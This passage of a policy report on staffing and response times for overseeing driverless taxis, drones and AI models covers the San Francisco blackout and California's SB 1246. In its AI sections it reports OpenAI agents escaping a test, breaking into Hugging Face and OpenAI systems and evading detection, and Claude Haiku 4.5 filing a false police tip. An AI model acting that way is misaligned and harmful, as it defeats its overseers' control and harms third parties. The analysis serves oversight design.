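The arithmetic above assumes that taxis need help independently. A large team copes well with independent requests, since a quiet moment in Phoenix offsets a busy one in Los Angeles. It loses this advantage when a power cut or flood means hundreds of vehicles need help at once.

Suppose each taxi in the fleet normally makes one request an hour. One evening the traffic lights go out in part of a city where 300 taxis are working. Each of them reaches a dark junction every two minutes and asks for confirmation before crossing. Together they make 9,000 requests an hour, while the other 2,700 taxis make their usual 2,700. The total of 11,700 would keep 98 assistants busy, so a problem affecting a tenth of the fleet overwhelms the team that serves all of it, and passengers in cities with working traffic lights also have to wait.

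If the power returns after an hour, the day's average is about 3,360 requests an hour, enough to occupy 28 assistants. A company that reported this average would appear to have more than twice the staff it needed. A regulator should therefore ask the company for the most requests it expects in any five or ten minutes, and which event it assumes would cause them.

### The San Francisco blackout

Something close to this example happened in the blackout of 20 December 2025, which affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo taxis spent some time in the affected area, according to the company's filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (Waymo, 2026).

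Waymo designs its taxis to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles halt and take turns. The taxis can usually do this unaided, but they sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for a reply. Some signals had failed by noon, and this arrangement worked without notable problems for the first few hours. At about 3 PM, Waymo began calling some taxis back because its own facilities had also lost power.

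At about 5 PM, requests rose well above their usual level. Remote assistants took longer to answer, and some taxis stood at dark junctions while they waited, which added to the congestion. The sun had set a few minutes earlier, though Waymo does not mention darkness as a cause in its account. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 PM and worked faster to park the taxis or bring them back. Service resumed the next day, except in areas that still had no power.

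The blackout created a queue of taxis and another of people calling about them. The California State Assembly paper records 31 calls that the city's emergency dispatchers made during this time. One caller was on hold for 53 minutes, nearly as long as the time between the surge in requests and the suspension of service.

During the 11 hours, Waymo's taxis logged 1,593 stoppage events in the affected area. The commission defines a stoppage event as a stop of 120 seconds or more in which a driverless vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. At most 829 taxis were involved, with an average of almost two stoppages each. Some politicians have mistaken the number of events for the number of vehicles. *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, a press release from Senator Dave Cortese's office, refers to about 1,500 stalled taxis.

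Waymo gives several reasons for treating the count with caution:

- More than 96% of the stoppages ended with the taxi driving on autonomously.
- The stoppages did not all happen at dark signals. Some may have resulted from congestion, other drivers' erratic behaviour or an ordinary wait behind a stationary vehicle.
- Without an expert review of each stoppage, Waymo cannot always be certain that the taxi needed the help it received.
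- The few taxis that staff had to retrieve included some that had parked out of the way of traffic.

Waymo's caveats are fair, because the measure counts stops rather than obstructions, and a taxi that waits two and a half minutes in a queue of cars does little harm. But they would be more persuasive if Waymo had also said how long the stoppages lasted, since a taxi that eventually drives on may first have blocked a junction for half an hour. The commission asked for this information, but Waymo gave no durations beyond the two-minute threshold.

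Waymo also said that it could not speak for the experience of firefighters and police officers, and that it knew of two cases in which they had moved a taxi themselves. Its account does not give the number of remote assistants on duty that evening, so outsiders cannot tell whether Waymo had too few or whether no realistic number would have been enough.

Waymo's two main changes since then reduce the need for staff rather than add more. An internal alert now warns the company when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so it can respond sooner. It can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the taxis more information and makes them less likely to request confirmation. Waymo says these measures will prevent similar problems and the commission does not need to address the blackout in its rules.

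Reducing the number of requests is probably a better solution for dark signals than hiring more assistants. A company that hired enough assistants for the worst hour of the year would leave most of them idle the rest of the time. Assistants who approve hundreds of nearly identical crossings may also stop checking them carefully.

However, both changes are designed for power cuts. An earthquake that covers the streets with debris would prompt different requests, and marking a region as dark would not answer them. To handle a problem nobody has foreseen, the company needs spare staff or must decide early to take vehicles off the road. Waymo has a team of incident managers on duty around the clock and more than 100 specialists to support them. They coordinate the company's response, but Waymo has not said whether they can also answer requests from taxis.

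San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, has suggested that the DMV consider requiring an emergency operations plan that sets out what vehicles and remote staff should do in a natural disaster, a power cut or a communications failure. The most useful part of such a plan would be a threshold for withdrawing vehicles. For instance, a company might commit to stop taking new passengers once the average wait for a remote assistant passed 60 seconds. On 20 December, such a rule might have triggered the suspension half an hour or more earlier.

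### Staff who go to the vehicle

Some vehicles need a person on the spot. According to Waymo, more than 96% of the stoppages in the blackout ended without a retrieval, which leaves fewer than 64 that needed one. That is still a lot of work for a few crews in a city full of traffic jams. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses says little information is available about how many people Waymo has for this work or whether it employs them directly.

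A single vehicle can also cause serious trouble if nobody is nearby. In August 2025, a driverless vehicle got stuck close to a grass fire near Redwood City, south of San Francisco, and nobody could redirect it. A highway patrol officer took about half an hour to get in and move it.

From July 2028, SB 1246 requires a manufacturer to dispatch a "local incident technician" immediately after a crash or obstruction that requires someone on site, or when an emergency official asks for one. If many vehicles fail at once and could endanger traffic or delay emergency services, the manufacturer must also tell local authorities where the vehicles are and, where appropriate, send technicians to those it cannot recover remotely.

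The law requires a contractor that supplies technicians to employ at least 50 of them, unless it uses a tow truck operator whose company has an arrangement with the police or a transport agency. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026) called an earlier version of this rule "seemingly arbitrary", since a small towing company nearby might arrive sooner than a large contractor's employee. The exception for towing companies in the final version partly addresses this criticism. *SB 1246* also acknowledged that the rule could create jobs and that emergency officials would prefer to deal with someone who knew the vehicles.

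The law takes a more promising approach to technicians. The DMV must write guidelines on their response times, and in doing so must consider the size and concentration of each fleet and whether the manufacturer has enough technicians for several incidents at once. It therefore has to consider how many people are available at the busiest times, which the rules for remote staff leave largely to the manufacturer.

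### Permits and qualifications

California requires every remote driver to have an individual permit. Applicants must have held a driving licence for three years, have no negligent-operator points and hold the right class of licence for the vehicle. They must also complete training, and the manufacturer must remove anyone who no longer qualifies. Remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for no more than 11 hours within a 14-hour shift. Remote drivers of lighter vehicles have no such limit, although the state limits the hours of ordinary taxi drivers.

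Remote assistants in California need a valid driving licence and training, but not a permit. The California DMV originally proposed requiring one, but dropped the proposal because remote assistants give guidance while the vehicle keeps control of the driving, and because they join and leave companies so often that individual permits would burden the industry. SFMTA had supported the permit proposal and also wanted remote staff to be available to police officers investigating a crash.

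The first reason is only partly convincing. A remote assistant does not steer, but a mistaken answer can still lead a vehicle to do something dangerous, as when a Waymo taxi illegally passed a school bus. The second reason could equally support closer oversight, because high turnover means that many assistants are new to the job. However, the DMV intended the permit mainly to check driving records, and a clean driving record is weak evidence that someone can interpret a scene on a screen. Dropping the permit may therefore have reduced safety less than it first appears. The manufacturer must still keep licence records for its assistants.

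By contrast, Germany's ordinance, as issued in 2022, required the Technical Supervisor to have an engineering degree or a state technician's qualification in a relevant field, such as vehicle technology. This should help a supervisor understand why a vehicle has stopped, but it also shrinks the pool of candidates, which makes it harder to find extra people for a night shift or an emergency.

### Where remote staff work

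About half of Waymo's remote assistants work in the Philippines, and the rest are in Arizona and Michigan. None of the other six companies that replied to Senator Markey uses remote staff overseas. Waymo's arrangement is legal in California because the DMV accepts foreign driving licences.

The state's much stricter 2024 draft would have required all remote assistants and remote drivers to be in California. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority supported this requirement in its comments on the draft (SFCTA, 2024). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), which represents carmakers, argued that it had no apparent safety benefit and could deter companies based elsewhere.

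SB 1246 was then scaled back in a similar way. In May 2026, the bill required remote assistants, remote drivers and local technicians to be in the United States and to hold a California licence. The Assembly Committee on Transportation pointed out that only California residents can obtain that licence, so the rule would have excluded workers in other states. The committee doubted that the courts would accept this. It also argued that remote assistants should not need a US licence because they do not drive.

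The enacted law applies the location rule only to remote drivers, who must be in the United States and hold a licence valid for driving in California. Waymo says it does not use remote drivers, so its assistants in the Philippines can continue as before. This outcome does not fit the law's opening findings, which describe a location in the United States as a public safety need for anyone "providing remote input" to a vehicle, because longer distances may add latency. Remote assistants provide most of that input, but the binding sections do not apply the location rule to them.

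Only some of the aims behind a location rule concern safety. Latency matters for urgent commands, though a regulator could limit it directly. Familiarity with local traffic law matters too, but staff in Manila can learn California's school bus rules, which staff in Michigan may not know. A domestic location makes it easier for investigators to interview staff and for courts to compel them to give evidence. The Service Employees International Union, which sponsored the bill, also wanted the new jobs to stay in the United States because driverless vehicles replace American drivers. That is a legitimate political aim, but it is not evidence that remote staff abroad make worse decisions.

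Location can also affect how well a company copes with a disaster. A storm where the taxis operate is unlikely to cut power to assistants in another country, and different time zones make night shifts easier to fill. A company with centres far apart is therefore better prepared than one with its entire team in the affected city, provided that each centre can take over another's work.

Congress may set national rules. Markey has asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate companies' use of remote assistants, and Axios reported that he said legislation with "strong, enforceable regulations" was in preparation.

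### Staffing a shutdown of an AI model

The draft text of the AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain the technical ability to shut a model down, but not to keep anyone on duty who can use it. A company with a well-designed shutdown function could comply even if the only engineers with the necessary credentials were unreachable.

Fully shutting down an AI model takes far fewer people than a driverless taxi fleet needs, because one command can stop hundreds of servers. The company mainly needs someone on duty at all hours with the authority and access to give that command. Filling one post around the clock takes at least five people who each work 40 hours a week, with little allowance for holidays or illness. The company might require two people to approve a shutdown to prevent a mistake or sabotage, which would take about twice as many staff. The cloud companies that host copies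 of the model also need people on duty.

More selective measures could create a queue like Waymo's. Suppose an attack involves 2,000 suspicious accounts, and a staff member needs 10 minutes to decide whether to suspend each one. A team of 20 would take nearly 17 hours to review them all. The company would have to choose between suspending innocent customers without review and leaving some of the attackers active for most of a day.

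## How quickly intervention must happen

Having enough staff does not guarantee that they will act in time. An intervention has six stages, and a delay at any of them postpones the result:

1. A person or a monitoring program notices the problem.
2. The news reaches someone with the authority and the tools to act.
3. That person decides what to do.
4. They send the command.
5. The machine complies.
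6. Someone confirms that the problem is over.

Suppose a driverless taxi stops across the exit of a fire station. A firefighter notices it after a minute, calls the company and waits 20 seconds for an answer. Explaining the problem takes 90 seconds, and the remote assistant needs another 30 to choose a new position for the taxi. The command arrives in a fraction of a second, and the taxi takes 40 seconds to clear the exit. The intervention takes four minutes in total, but California's limit on answering emergency calls covers only the 20 seconds before someone picked up.

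Most rules time only part of this sequence.

| Rule | Clock starts | Clock stops | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, emergency calls | An official rings the emergency line or uses the vehicle's voice device | A member of the remote staff answers | 30 seconds |
| California, closed areas | The manufacturer receives an official's message | The manufacturer directs its fleet to leave or avoid the area | Two minutes |
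| California, obstruction penalty (from July 2028) | An official requests a technician | The vehicle stops obstructing | 30 minutes |
| Germany, deactivation | The vehicle signals the need | The Technical Supervisor deactivates it | "Without delay" |
| European drone guidance | The pilot gives a command | The drone carries it out | Three or five seconds, depending on the airspace |
| AI Kill Switch Act, shutdown order | The government issues the order | The company confirms that it has complied | "As soon as practicable" |
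| AI Kill Switch Act, incident report | The company becomes aware of the incident | The company submits its report | 15 days |

None of these clocks starts when the problem does.

### California's limits of 30 seconds and two minutes

The 30-second limit applies to both the emergency telephone line and the voice device in the vehicle. The California DMV requires the person who answers to have "situational awareness" of the vehicle, so a recorded menu or an ordinary customer service agent would not satisfy the rule. The rule makes no exception for periods of high call volume. If companies comply, no one would wait as long as the caller who was on hold for 53 minutes during the San Francisco blackout.

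However, the limit covers only the time until the conversation starts. A remote assistant who answers in five seconds meets it even if getting the taxi out of the road then takes 40 minutes. The safety case must describe response times for remote assistance, but the state sets no maximum for them.

The two-minute limit applies to how quickly the manufacturer directs its fleet, not how quickly the vehicles leave the closed area. A taxi 600 metres inside the area and moving at 10 km/h needs more than three and a half minutes to get out after the direction arrives. A taxi that is already stuck may not be able to leave at all.

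The limit also helps only if the official and the manufacturer have set up the system in advance. Once an official gives notice that they want to send such messages, the manufacturer has 30 business days, or about six weeks, to provide the necessary information. A town that gives notice only after a wildfire starts may not benefit from the two-minute rule until long after the fire is out. From July 2028, manufacturers must also acknowledge each message within two minutes, so the official will at least know whether it arrived.

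Neither limit sets a time for clearing a blocked road.

### The 30-minute penalty

California's legislature came closer to setting a deadline for the result when it passed SB 1246 in 2026. *California Will Fine Robotaxi Companies If Their Vehicles Block First Responders* (Moon, 2026) summarises the new rule as a penalty for blocking first responders for more than 30 minutes. The official text, which GovBuddy reproduces, is more favourable to companies, because the 30 minutes run "from the moment an emergency response official requests a local incident technician".

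An official will often request a technician only after remote staff have failed to solve the problem. Suppose a taxi blocks a street at 8:00 during a fire. A fire captain calls the company at 8:05, the remote assistant spends ten minutes trying to move the taxi, and the captain asks for a technician at 8:15. The company faces no obstruction penalty until after 8:45, when the taxi has blocked the street for 45 minutes.

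A long wait on the telephone could further delay the start of the 30-minute period. Officials may request a technician through the emergency line or the vehicle's voice device, but a caller still on hold has arguably not requested anything yet. A company that broke the 30-second rule might then gain extra time under the 30-minute rule. Courts could prevent this by treating the call itself as the request, and officials could protect themselves by asking for a technician at the start of every call.

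The half-hour delay near Redwood City, which Senator Dave Cortese's office cites in support of the bill, shows how much it matters when the penalty period starts. If the same delay happened after July 2028 and the officer asked for a technician ten minutes into trying to move the vehicle, the obstruction would end 20 minutes into the penalty period, and the company would owe nothing under this rule.

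The maximum penalty is $10,000 for each vehicle. A city attorney or county counsel must bring the case, and the court may consider circumstances beyond the manufacturer's control. A company that fails to immediately dispatch a technician faces a separate penalty of up to $5,000 per violation.

The DMV must adopt guidelines by 1 July 2028 on how quickly a dispatched technician should reach the scene, but the penalties do not apply to a breach of them. The section requiring the guidelines takes effect that same day, so the DMV's formal duty to adopt them begins only then. It can start work earlier, and will need to if companies are to have time to prepare.

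Earlier drafts of the bill were stricter. The May 2026 version would have required obstructing vehicles to be removed within five minutes, according to a California Assembly analysis. The Reason Foundation objected to another draft that would have required technicians to respond within ten minutes of an incident wherever it happened.

That objection is reasonable, since a ten-minute limit is harder to meet on a mountain road than in central San Francisco. But the five-minute draft limited how long the road stays blocked, which is what matters to a fire crew. The legislature could have kept a short limit for vehicles that remote staff can move and set a longer one, adjusted for distance, for vehicles that need a technician. Conklin (2026) points out in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* that companies do not have to send anyone until the law takes effect in 2028.

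### Drone rules and automatic avoidance

Drone rules mostly set no time limit for a person to respond. Neither the EU's duty to end a dangerous flight nor the flight coordinator's duty in the proposed Part 108 specifies a number of seconds.

Europe's most specific figures are for how quickly the drone itself should act. Aviation authorities there commonly use a method called the Specific Operations Risk Assessment to judge riskier flights. Its guidance allows up to five seconds between the pilot's command and the drone's response where the drone is unlikely to meet crewed aircraft, and up to three seconds in busier airspace. A drone that avoids other aircraft by descending should be able to reach a safe height within a minute.

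Regulators do not rely on the drone's pilot alone to prevent collisions, because the pilot may have too little time to act. Suppose a helicopter flying at 60 metres per second and a drone flying at 20 are heading straight towards each other. If the helicopter first appears on the pilot's screen when it is 1.6 km from the drone, they will meet in 20 seconds. If the pilot takes 10 seconds to notice and decide, and the drone takes another five to respond, only five seconds remain. A drone that descends at 5 metres per second will drop 25 metres in that time.

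Automatic avoidance removes the human stages from this sequence, so it makes sense for Part 108 to rely on it to prevent collisions. But it works only for hazards the equipment can detect. If people gather in the field where a drone is about to land, the flight coordinator may be the only one who can prevent an accident, and the proposal does not specify how quickly the coordinator must act.

### Timing in the AI Kill Switch Act

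The draft text from the U.S. Congress sets exact deadlines for asking the government to reconsider a shutdown order, but no deadline in hours for the shutdown itself. The company must confirm "as soon as practicable" that it has carried out the order.

One argument for flexible wording is that copies on customers' private networks take longer to stop than those on the company's own servers. But the company and the government could disagree about what is practicable while the model keeps running. The Secretary of Homeland Security could probably reduce this risk by setting deadlines in the order, such as one hour for the company's own servers and a day for its cloud partners' servers.

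The 15-day limit for incident reports starts when the company becomes aware of the incident. California's SB 53 uses the same 15 days, but shortens the limit to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under both, a company with poor monitoring gets more time to report an incident because it finds out later.

### How long OpenAI took to notice

The best-documented example of slow detection is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI models that had escaped from a test. Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlights the early warnings, and Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* summarises Hugging Face's record of the attack.

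| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents used the internet during tests without permission | A team inside OpenAI |
| 27 June | An alert reported suspicious activity, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue | OpenAI's monitoring tool and on-call staff |
| 8–9 July | The main attack began | Nobody |
| 11 July | Agents entered Hugging Face's production systems | Nobody at OpenAI |
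| 13 July | Hugging Face cut off the agents' access | Hugging Face's security team and its AI tools |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing who was behind it | The public, including OpenAI |
| 19 July | Agents broke into OpenAI's own systems and set off an alert | OpenAI's monitoring tool |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to Hugging Face | OpenAI, with help from Hugging Face |
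| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | The public |
| 23 July | Staff reported that all work with the model family had stopped | OpenAI |
| 25 July | OpenAI stopped all training and inference for the main model involved | OpenAI |
| 29 July | OpenAI found and shut down another saved version from the same family | OpenAI |

OpenAI received the alert that led to its response 10 or 11 days after the main attack began, when Hugging Face had already ended the intrusion. An emergency stop button at OpenAI, however fast, would not have helped Hugging Face during those days because nobody at OpenAI knew there was a reason to press it. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) describes monitoring systems that failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation.

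Even the alert of 19 July reported only unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems, and staff initially saw no connection to Hugging Face. They made the connection the next day, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That is true, but the team discovered it through the agents' later break-in at OpenAI itself. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, the company might have learned what had happened only from Hugging Face's investigators.

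According to OpenAI's report, the agents went from running code on a single Hugging Face machine to having administrative access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. A monitoring team that reviews alerts once a day could fail to notice the escalation until it was over. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over roughly four and a half days, or about 160 an hour.

Hugging Face did better, cutting off access about two days after the agents entered its production systems on a Saturday. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that the second stage, getting the news to someone who could act, had been too slow at the weekend.

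The victim, Hugging Face, also had no way to ask for a shutdown. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that the company went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. A firefighter can read a company's name on the side of a taxi, but Hugging Face could not tell which developer to call. An emergency telephone line for AI developers, modelled on California's, would not have helped until someone identified the source.

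The failure on 27 June was different. The monitoring tool raised an alert and people looked into it, so the first two stages worked. The delay came from the decision, 11 days before the main attack, to let the evaluation continue. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

Once OpenAI understood the problem, its first steps were quick. In the early hours of 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used to exchange messages. But the last known version did not go offline until 29 July, 10 days after the alert, so the shutdown took almost as long as the detection. This was partly because OpenAI kept widening what it wanted to stop, from one evaluation to a whole family of models.

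The version found on 29 July also shows why confirmation needs its own stage. Staff had reported on 23 July that all work with the model family had stopped. If OpenAI had confirmed compliance with a government order that day, the confirmation would have been wrong, even if everyone involved believed it. The Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary to verify a company's confirmation, but sets no deadline for doing so.

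The bill's exemption for structured testing might exclude this incident, but the incident's dates show how the 15-day reporting limit would work. If OpenAI became aware on 20 July, its report would have been due on 4 August, nearly four weeks after the attack began. If the 27 June alert had counted as awareness, the report would have been due on 12 July, during the intrusion. The draft bill does not define awareness, so a company whose staff saw an alert but misjudged it could argue for the later date.

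### The false police tip

The second case involved a single action in July 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic described this type of behaviour on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | The model submitted the false tip, which ended up marked as spam |
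| About two months later | Anthropic had found the submission and told the police |
| 9 October | Anthropic published its report on unintended actions and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations |

The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The spam label probably limited the harm, but a more convincing tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person during those two months.

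A shutdown function could not have stopped the false tip to the police, because submitting a form takes seconds and was finished before anyone might have noticed. The police needed a quick warning that the tip was false. For actions like this, a limit on how long the company can take to tell the people affected would be more useful than a limit on how long it can take to shut down the model.

### A fast command after slow detection

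Suppose that at 10 PM on a Friday, a hospital's AI agent starts copying 500 patient records a minute to an outside server. The developer's monitoring program raises an alert at 6 AM, but sends it to an inbox that nobody reads until 9:30. An engineer spends 20 minutes confirming that the copying is unauthorised and then orders the model to stop. It stops 30 seconds later.

| Stage | Time taken | Records copied |
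|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 8 hours | 240,000 |
| Reaching someone | 3 hours 30 minutes | 105,000 |
| Deciding | 20 minutes | 10,000 |
| Sending the command and complying | 30 seconds | 250 |

The agent copied more than 355,000 records, even though the developer could truthfully advertise a 30-second shutdown and would have complied with a rule requiring shutdown within a minute of the command. An instantaneous shutdown would have prevented the copying of only 250 records. An alert that reached the engineer's phone within five minutes would have prevented the copying of about 102,500, and detecting the copying after ten minutes instead of eight hours would have prevented the copying of 235,000.

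The slowest stage of intervention depends on the machine. In the San Francisco blackout, the taxis reported their difficulties immediately, and the delay came from waiting for an assistant. In both AI incidents, the models did not alert the company. A regulator that applied the 30-second telephone rule for vehicles to AI would be setting a time limit on a stage that may not be the main cause of delay.

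### What a useful time limit would measure

A useful time limit would run from the first sign of a problem in the operator's records until the harm stops. For a driverless taxi, this could be the time between stopping in a traffic lane and leaving it, which the vehicle can log to the second. For an AI model, it could be the time between the first logged action outside the agent's permitted environment and the last action by any copy.

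Operators would object that a sign can be obvious in hindsight but almost invisible beforehand. One suspicious log line among millions may mean nothing to the person who sees it. This is a fair objection to an automatic fine, but a weaker one to measuring and reporting the delay. A regulator could require companies to report the full interval and penalize only the part after an alert or an outside complaint. The regulator would also have to require companies to keep logs, since otherwise they could shorten their reported delays by recording less.

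The limit should apply to the slowest cases as well as the average. If a company clears 99 blocked roads in two minutes each and leaves one blocked for 100 minutes, its average is just under three minutes, but an ambulance stuck on that last road could wait more than an hour and a half.

A very short limit could also make staff act before they understand the situation. They might order a taxi to move while a firefighter is crouching in front of it, or cut off a model that a hospital is using. One solution is to set a short limit for a temporary, reversible measure, such as holding a vehicle still or pausing an agent's access to the internet, and a longer one for deciding what to do next. With these limits, OpenAI's on-call staff could have paused the evaluation on 27 June while they investigated, without first having to establish that the alert was serious.

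## Whether remote staff understand the situation and decide correctly

A remote assistant can be on duty, well connected and quick to answer, and still be wrong. In Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, a Waymo taxi correctly stopped for a school bus, then drove past it because an assistant gave the wrong answer to a question.

### The school bus in Austin

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings from the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. At about 7:55 AM, a westbound school bus was stopped in the right lane of an undivided road to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An automated taxi with nobody on board was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to make the stop that Texas law requires.

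Three cars overtook the bus in the lane beside it. The taxi sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan. Another car, travelling in the same direction as the taxi, passed the bus before the assistant answered "No". The taxi then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Nobody was hit.

The preliminary report does not explain what the assistant saw or why they answered as they did. The taxi was facing east about half an hour after sunrise, so glare may have hidden the red lights. The assistant may also have watched other cars pass the bus and concluded that it was not loading. Latency is a less likely cause because the bus was standing still, so a short delay would hardly have changed the picture.

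The wording of the question may have contributed, because it combines whether the vehicle is a school bus with whether its signals are on, and an assistant could answer "No" because of either. A wrong "No" sent the taxi past children, whereas a wrong "Yes" would only have kept it waiting until the bus left. It would be safer to ask the two questions separately and keep the taxi stationary unless a second assistant agreed that the signals were off.

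All seven companies that answered Senator Edward J. Markey said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff, according to his office. But this taxi presumably requested help with the signals because its software could not interpret them reliably, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer.

Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were ordinary cars, so drivers at the scene made the same mistake as the remote assistant. But the taxi had already stopped safely, and the assistant's intervention led it to pass the bus illegally.

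Another case had a better outcome. After a Waymo taxi hit a pupil in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, an assistant in Novi called the emergency services and later directed the taxi to the kerb, according to the NTSB. This assistant knew a collision had happened and did not have to interpret an ambiguous picture.

### Later findings

Waymo had already recalled its software because of school buses. According to the company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), a taxi that had stopped for a bus might calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on. Waymo finished updating the software on 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the Austin failure in January. That failure appears to have a different cause, since the taxi stayed stopped until it received the wrong answer.

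In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began reviewing whether the recall had fixed the problem. Most of the incidents it is examining happened after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) describes the January case as part of this wider investigation. The agency will need to separate the software's errors from the assistants', because an update that fixes one may not fix the other.

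The NTSB is also investigating an incident on 25 March, as Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported. The board's preliminary report on the January incident does not state a probable cause. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

### Understanding a scene from cold

Researchers use "situation awareness" to mean a person's grasp of what is around them, what it means and what is likely to happen next. In Austin, this meant seeing the red lights, understanding that children were boarding, and expecting that one might cross the road. A driver builds this picture during the journey, but a remote assistant has to build it from a video feed after the request arrives, without the sounds and movements a driver would notice.

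*Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) examined what people understand from such video. Ten participants watched eight clips of driving on four types of road. When each clip stopped, they described what was happening and what could happen next. This method can reveal details that a fixed list of questions would miss, but it does not show how often a trained assistant would misread a scene.

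Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared road vehicles with drones in a larger experiment, *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*. Eighteen people monitored a simulated vehicle or drone that travelled by itself for about 10 seconds before up to three others converged on it at 15 metres per second. Participants used screens, a vest that vibrated on the side of the approaching hazard, or both. They identified where the hazards had come from and rated their own awareness.

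With screens alone, the average awareness score was 21.3 for the road vehicle and 16.0 for the drone. Drone hazards could come from 14 positions at three heights, compared with eight positions around the road vehicle. Adding the vest raised the drone score to 21.5, close to the road vehicle's score with screens alone, and did not significantly increase the workload.

These scores are participants' own ratings, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge reflect confidence more than accuracy. This is a serious limitation because an assistant who confidently gives a wrong answer is more dangerous than one who asks for help. Participants also had 10 seconds to settle in and no deadline for responding, whereas an assistant helping a taxi at a busy junction may have to respond quickly, without time to settle in.

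### Losing attention during long monitoring

Someone may monitor machines for hours without seeing an emergency, and their attention tends to fade. In laboratory studies going back to 1948, people became less likely to detect brief signals the longer they watched. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) describes two possible reasons. People may become worse at telling a signal from its background, or they may become more reluctant to report one. Rest breaks might help with the first problem, and assuring staff that nobody will punish them for a false alarm might help with the second.

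There is much less evidence from real workplaces. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* counts 608 indexed studies of the problem, but only four in real-world settings. Two of these involved radar operators, whose work is a reasonable comparison for monitoring drones on a screen:

- In one, performance fell after 30 minutes for operators searching for submarines and after 45 minutes for those searching for aircraft. The published account was brief and did not give the number of operators.
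- In the other, researchers mixed simulated data into live air traffic data and found no decline among 16 operators.

This evidence is too limited to set a maximum shift length for drone pilots, but it would be unwise to assume that a pilot will notice a danger as reliably in the sixth hour of a quiet shift as in the first.

Fading attention matters most for staff who may have to notice a danger themselves, such as Europe's drone pilots and China's remote safety officers. Staff who mainly respond to requests, such as Waymo's assistants, are more at risk of accepting whatever the machine proposes.

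### Relying on the machine's suggestion

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. A remote assistant can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* calls this "disuse", and calls accepting incorrect advice "misuse". For a driverless taxi, misuse could mean approving a turn into the path of a cyclist, and disuse could mean leaving the taxi stuck behind a parked lorry that it could safely pass.

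*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* tested how the display affects these errors. In each of 200 simulated missions, 131 students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send to a search area after seeing which one the software recommended. In half of the missions, the display explained more about why the software recommended that vehicle. About half of the students also saw how confident the software was. The additional explanation improved students' judgement of when to follow the recommendation, but the confidence information did not.

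When a driverless taxi needs approval for a manoeuvre, it should probably highlight what it has detected, such as a flashing light or a person beside the road. A label reading "92% confident" may do little to help the remote assistant find a mistake.

Removing the machine's suggestion could make decisions worse. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues used a similar task in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* and found that recommendations made people faster and more accurate. Additional information improved their decisions only when it came with a recommendation. These findings come from simulations, in which a bad choice cannot injure anyone, so they are better evidence about how to design a display than about how many errors to expect on the road.

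The taxi's question in Austin did not propose an answer, and the taxi relied on the remote assistant's reply, so over-reliance on the machine does not obviously explain the error. A company that wants independent judgement on dangerous questions could word them neutrally, as here, but it would then need another safeguard against a wrong answer.

### Handling several machines at once

A remote assistant who moves from one vehicle to another has to understand a new scene each time while remembering what the previous vehicle still needs. *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* points out that the interface and the goal may change too, which ordinary drivers rarely face.

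Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, gave 23 people up to four simultaneous requests from simulated vehicles approaching roadworks. Participants had two minutes to guide all the vehicles through. Depending on the trial, they drew a path, placed points along it, or chose one the vehicle offered. The researchers measured how far the vehicles strayed from the middle of a lane, and participants rated their workload on a 20-point scale.

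| Simultaneous requests | Total deviation, all vehicles | Total divided by number of vehicles | Deviation adjusted for progress along the route | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
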